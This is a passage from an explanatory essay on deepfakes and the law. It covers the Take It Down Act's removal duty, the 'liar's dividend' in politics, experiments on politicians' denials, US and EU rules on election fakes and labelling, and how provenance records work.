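The second part took effect on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces it. The FTC (2026) says a platform must remove the image, and any identical copies it knows of, within 48 hours of a valid request. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, for example, requires a signature, enough information to find the image, a short good-faith statement that the subject did not consent, and contact details. The victim doesn't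 have to find the maker or prove that anyone was deceived. According to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, a platform that refuses risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per offence.

So far the FTC has mostly sent letters about the Take It Down Act. Shortly before the deadline, it reminded 15 companies of their duties, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, according to Fox LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026). On 20 May it warned a dozen "nudify" services. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, invites complaints about platforms that miss the 48-hour limit for removing images. There is no sign yet that the FTC has taken a platform to court under the Act.

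Other pressure has closed sites more directly. Mrdeepfakes.com shut a year before the removal duty began, and its operators blamed a "critical service provider" that had stopped working with them. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized web domains used to publish forged nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

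A platform's duty to remove an image also begins only when someone requests it. By the time a schoolgirl files her request, her classmates may have saved the picture to their phones, where the platform can't delete it. Many of the Grok images may fall outside this duty, because a picture of a woman in a bikini may not count as intimate.

Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology targets the tools themselves, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Mike Masnick of Techdirt has no sympathy for the apps or for Musk, but he calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and expects it to fail on free-speech grounds. xAI is also defending itself against people who hold it responsible for Grok's images, and Techdirt reported that the company sued one of its own users over them that same month. Those cases may test how far a company can rely on protections for user posts when its own software generated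 the image.

The main objection to the Take It Down Act is that it invites wrongful removals. A platform risks a large penalty for leaving up an unlawful image, but little more than an annoyed user for deleting a lawful one. When it has thousands of requests and 48 hours to decide, its cheapest policy is to delete whatever anyone complains about. Someone could exploit that to get consensual adult work removed, or a news photograph that embarrasses them.

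Defenders can reply that the duty covers a narrow class of pictures, which a moderator can usually recognise at a glance, and that each request carries a signature and a good-faith statement. They can also point out that wrongly removing a lawful photograph does less harm than leaving a fake up, because a platform can restore the photograph a week later, but a woman can't recall a fake that has been spreading for a week. This is a good argument for the short deadline, but a weaker answer to abuse of the system, since a person willing to lie about a picture will probably also sign the form. Requiring platforms to offer an appeal after the removal would deal with much of that problem without extending the victim's 48-hour wait.

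## Political fakes and the denial of genuine evidence

The 2019 headline credited to Romano presented political deepfakes as a real threat, but no later article by them on generated images, voices or video has been confirmed. In a profile shown on the photo app Flashes, they call themselves a longtime culture writer, "formerly of Vox". The 2024 articles that RealClearBooks lists under their name are about subjects such as celebrities' fans and the film *Furiosa*. It is also unknown whether Romano has used the term "liar's dividend". The 2018 "double-edged warning" headline is consistent with the idea but doesn't show whether they used the term.

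### The liar's dividend

The term "liar's dividend" comes from two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*. Most of the harms they list happen because somebody believes a fake, but the liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. For example, a politician caught on a real recording says that a computer made it, and some of the public give the politician the benefit of the doubt because they have heard that computers can do this.

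A politician can call a genuine recording fake without forging anything. Chesney and Citron consider it riskier to forge a second recording that seems to contradict the first, because somebody might expose the forgery. A bare denial leaves investigators only the genuine recording to examine, and it is often hard to prove that nobody has altered a file.

Chesney and Citron argue that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a voter thinks there is a chance *f* that a damaging video is fake. Innocent politicians always deny fakes, and guilty ones deny genuine videos with probability *d*. After hearing a denial, the voter should put the chance of a fake at

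*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*d*)

Let *d* be one half. If the voter starts with 2% doubt about the footage, the denial raises it to about 4%. If years of alarming headlines have already raised that doubt to 20%, the same denial raises it to 33%. The denial then adds 13 points of doubt instead of two, and the liar also benefits from the doubt the headlines created. The experiments on warnings suggest that alarming headlines can have this effect, since a short warning made people more suspicious of genuine footage.

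The formula also implies that liars benefit most from the tactic while it is still fairly rare. If every guilty politician cries "deepfake", *d* equals one, and voters learn nothing new from a denial. Real voters don't reason this neatly, and Chesney and Citron expect many of them to use the existence of deepfakes as an excuse to believe what they already wanted to.

### Gabon, 2019

President Ali Bongo of Gabon fell ill on a trip to Saudi Arabia in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. Officials first blamed tiredness, and rumours spread that he was dead. At New Year the government released a video address in which he looked stiff and hardly blinked. A political opponent suggested the video was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers seized the national radio station and announced a coup, which failed within hours.

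Forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation in the video, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves*. The magazine concluded that the mere idea of deepfakes had made a precarious situation worse. A later study of the liar's dividend said the allegation had helped spur the coup.

Both accounts probably overstate the importance of the deepfake theory. In their broadcast, the soldiers said the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to do his job. That complaint makes most sense if they thought the man on the screen really was Bongo and that he was very ill. His government had also been evasive about his health for two months, which gave people good reason to distrust its videos whether or not they had heard of face swaps.

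Gabon also isn't a clear case of the liar's dividend, because the people who doubted the video weren't trying to escape blame for anything, and some may have been sincere. It better supports a broader point that Henry Ajder, who co-wrote Deeptrace's 2019 count, made to MIT Technology Review. Deeptrace had found no known disinformation campaign that used deepfakes. Ajder thought the "more tangible threat" at the time was that people could use the idea of deepfakes to make real things look fake.

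### The Harris crowd and the Swift fans

On 7 August 2024 Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, spoke to thousands of people at an airport near Detroit. Four days later Donald Trump claimed that nobody had been there and that a photograph of the crowd was AI-generated. Reporters had watched the rally, and news photographers and attendees had recorded it from many angles.

A week later, Trump posted an AI-made picture of Taylor Swift dressed as Uncle Sam, as though she had endorsed him, along with pictures of young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. At least some of these were also AI-made, according to Connecticut Public's *How AI-generated memes are changing the 2024 election* (2024). When Fox Business asked about them, he said that "somebody else generated them". Swift endorsed Harris in September and gave the fake endorsement as one of her reasons for speaking up.

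Within eight days, Trump had claimed that a real crowd was fake and shared fake images of supporters as though they were real. The first claim closely fits Chesney and Citron's description, except that he was trying to make Harris look less popular, not to escape a scandal. The crowd was also a poor choice of evidence to deny because so many people could contradict him. A recording of a private conversation with one witness would be much easier to deny.

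PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* lists two other cases. Trump falsely said that a montage of his gaffes released by the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump Republicans, was AI-generated. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN linked him to offensive comments on a pornography forum, an explanation that one expert called "nearly impossible". Robinson was already behind when the story broke, and despite his denial he lost by almost 15 points in a state that Trump won.

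### Testing the dividend

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured how much such denials help politicians. They ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four held or was seeking office, so the experiments couldn't affect a live campaign. The researchers wrote the responses to the scandals themselves and randomly assigned them to participants.

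In the main experiments, some participants saw no response to the story, while others saw one of two claims that it was false. One appealed to uncertainty, with the idea that nobody can tell what is true any more. The other attacked the politician's opponents and invited supporters to rally round. Participants then rated, on five-point scales, whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

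In two of the experiments, with 2,503 and 4,432 people, some participants watched a video of the politician speaking and others read a transcript of it. The table gives the change in support compared with silence, in standard deviations. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| Type of denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
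| Attack on opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear gain | +0.14 |

Politicians gained meaningful support by denying scandals reported in text. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. In a further experiment, a fact-check eliminated the benefit.

It is less clear that the fear of fakes produces these gains. Claiming that a story was misinformation worked better than silence or an apology, but Schiff and colleagues say only that it was "at least as effective" as a simple denial. Politicians denied scandals long before anyone worried about deepfakes, and much of the benefit may come from denial itself. The denials also didn't consistently lower belief in the scandal, so some participants may have been showing loyalty to a politician they still thought was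 guilty.

The video results don't fit the prediction about public awareness very well either. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in 2021 to 8% in 2022, so appeals to uncertainty should have started to work against video, but they didn't. The attack on opponents did work in 2022, but that experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was high, and drew on a different pool of participants. The wording also differed between formats, since politicians in the video groups called the clip a deepfake, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one, while those in the text groups only had to say that the story was untrue.

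The finding that video is hard to deny is also the one most likely to be out of date, and the experiment should be repeated now. In late 2022 few people had seen a convincing AI-made video of a politician speaking. In December 2025 Fortune ran an article by Siwei Lyu, who researches deepfake detection, with a headline about voice cloning having crossed the "indistinguishable threshold".

Honest politicians face a related problem, because a true denial sounds just like a false one. In March 2025 a recording spread in which the vice president, JD Vance, seemed to insult Elon Musk. It had more than two million plays on TikTok alone. 404 Media's *Viral Audio of JD Vance Badmouthing Elon Musk Is Fake* reports that his spokesman called it "100% fake" and that detection software rated it as probably fake. If enough politicians falsely call real recordings fake, people will be less likely to believe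 a spokesman whose denial is true.

### Have political deepfakes changed votes?

No decisive political fake appeared in 2024, though many people had expected one. The attempt closest to what they feared came in January, when phone calls using a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Merica and Swenson (2024) pointed out in *Many political AI deepfakes are totally cartoonish* that many other fakes that year were too absurd to fool anyone.

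Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study misinformation, argued in their 2025 essay *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the alarm about AI and elections had been overblown. The usual reasons for this view predate deepfakes. False stories make up a small part of most people's news, the people who read them most tend to be committed partisans already, and any single message is one of many that a voter hears during a campaign. Hameleers and colleagues also question how persuasive political deepfakes are.

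This is a strong case against the idea that one fake speech will swing a national election, but it is less reassuring about political fakes in general. Researchers have mostly measured beliefs within minutes of showing people a clip, and no one can reliably count the votes a fake has changed. Even a tiny effect could matter in a close local race, where few reporters are around to check whether a clip is real.

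Some images also influence people without deceiving them. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, an apparently AI-made picture of a crying child in a boat, holding a puppy, drew millions of views, even after people had questioned its origin. Huo (2024) treats such pictures as propaganda in *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season*. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who shared the image, said its origin didn't matter to her. To her, it represented the suffering of real people. A survey asking whether she believed the child existed would not measure most of the picture's effect.

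The 2026 campaign brought more realistic material. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported on an AI-made ad about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. The ad was unlikely to fool most voters. But Sandra Cai, who founded a deepfake detection company, said that others, including one that Senate Republicans released in March, were realistic enough to influence even savvy viewers. Cai may be right about how realistic they are, but she has a commercial interest in concern about deepfakes, and realism alone doesn't show that the ads changed anyone's vote.

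### Laws against election deepfakes

Texas, like many other states, prohibits deepfakes meant to deceive voters. Common Dreams notes that the state's law covers only state races in the last 30 days before a vote, so it did not apply to the Talarico ad. A bill to drop the 30-day limit and require disclosure on paid AI-generated political content failed in the legislature.

California passed two broader laws in 2024, after Musk shared a parody ad that used a clone of Harris's voice to mock her. The first let people sue over deceptive AI-made election material distributed in the 120 days before a vote. The second required large platforms to remove or label such material. Christopher Kohls, who made the parody, challenged both laws, and Musk's company X challenged the second. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first law that October and struck down both in August 2025. He found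 that the first violated the First Amendment and that the second conflicted with Section 230. The first law allowed parody if it carried a label, but the required text was so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

Chesney and Citron had warned that a ban on deepfakes would threaten parodies of politicians. They cited a 2012 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Alvarez*, in which most of the justices agreed that speech does not lose its protection just because it is false. They thought courts might uphold narrower laws against particular harms. A fake call telling people not to vote is a much better target for such a law than a joke about a candidate.

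Laws that apply only when AI is used also don't cover cruder edits. KQED's *Can California Crack Down on Deepfakes Without Violating the First Amendment?* describes the alarm in 2019 over a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. The video's makers had only slowed the footage and adjusted the pitch of her voice.

All these laws cover fakes but not false claims that genuine evidence is fake. Trump's claim about the Harris crowd involved no altered picture, so an election-deepfake law would not have applied to it. A law against lying about genuine evidence would have prosecutors judge politicians' honesty, which is close to what the *Alvarez* justices feared. A liar could even use an election-deepfake law to threaten to sue a local newspaper over a real recording. The liar would probably lose in court, but perhaps not until after the election.

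### Labels and provenance records

The European Union relies on disclosure. Under its AI Act, companies that make generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must tell the audience. For obviously artistic or satirical work, a discreet notice is enough. These duties started on 2 August 2026, though the European Commission had proposed giving companies with generators already on sale some extra months to add the hidden marks.

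In October 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) examined misleading AI-made election images on Facebook, including fake veterans endorsing candidates, and found that the platform had labelled none of them. It also found no clear way for users to report an image as AI-made. The Center is a campaign group and chose the examples itself, so its findings don't show how often Facebook's labels fail overall, but labels are meant for images like these.

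Even a visible label may not stop a deepfake from influencing viewers. In experiments published in 2026, the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. Many of them still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning.

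Labelling addresses fakes but helps only a little against false denials of genuine evidence, because an unlabelled picture could be a real photograph or a fake by someone who ignored the rules.

A provenance record can help with both. It is a signed history attached to a file, and it works roughly like this:

1. A camera or program computes a short fingerprint of the picture, which would change if anyone altered the file.
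2. It signs the fingerprint, together with details such as the time and the device, using a secret key.
3. Editing software adds its own signed entry for each change.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signatures against public keys.

A record of a picture's origin can identify it as AI-generated. Fortune reported in May 2024 that TikTok would label posts automatically using Content Credentials, an Adobe-backed system for such records. A photographer can also use a record to show which camera took a picture and when, which would be useful if a politician claimed the picture was AI-made.

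Such a record would have added little in the Harris case, because Trump had already ignored plenty of evidence. It could matter more for a single clip with few witnesses. But a screenshot discards the record, many sites strip it from uploads, and people who want to deceive can use a generator that never adds one. A missing record therefore doesn't prove whether a clip is real or fake, though the public may come to think it does. Someone who secretly films a minister taking a bribe will probably remove the record to protect themselves, and the minister can then cite its absence as a sign that the video is fake.
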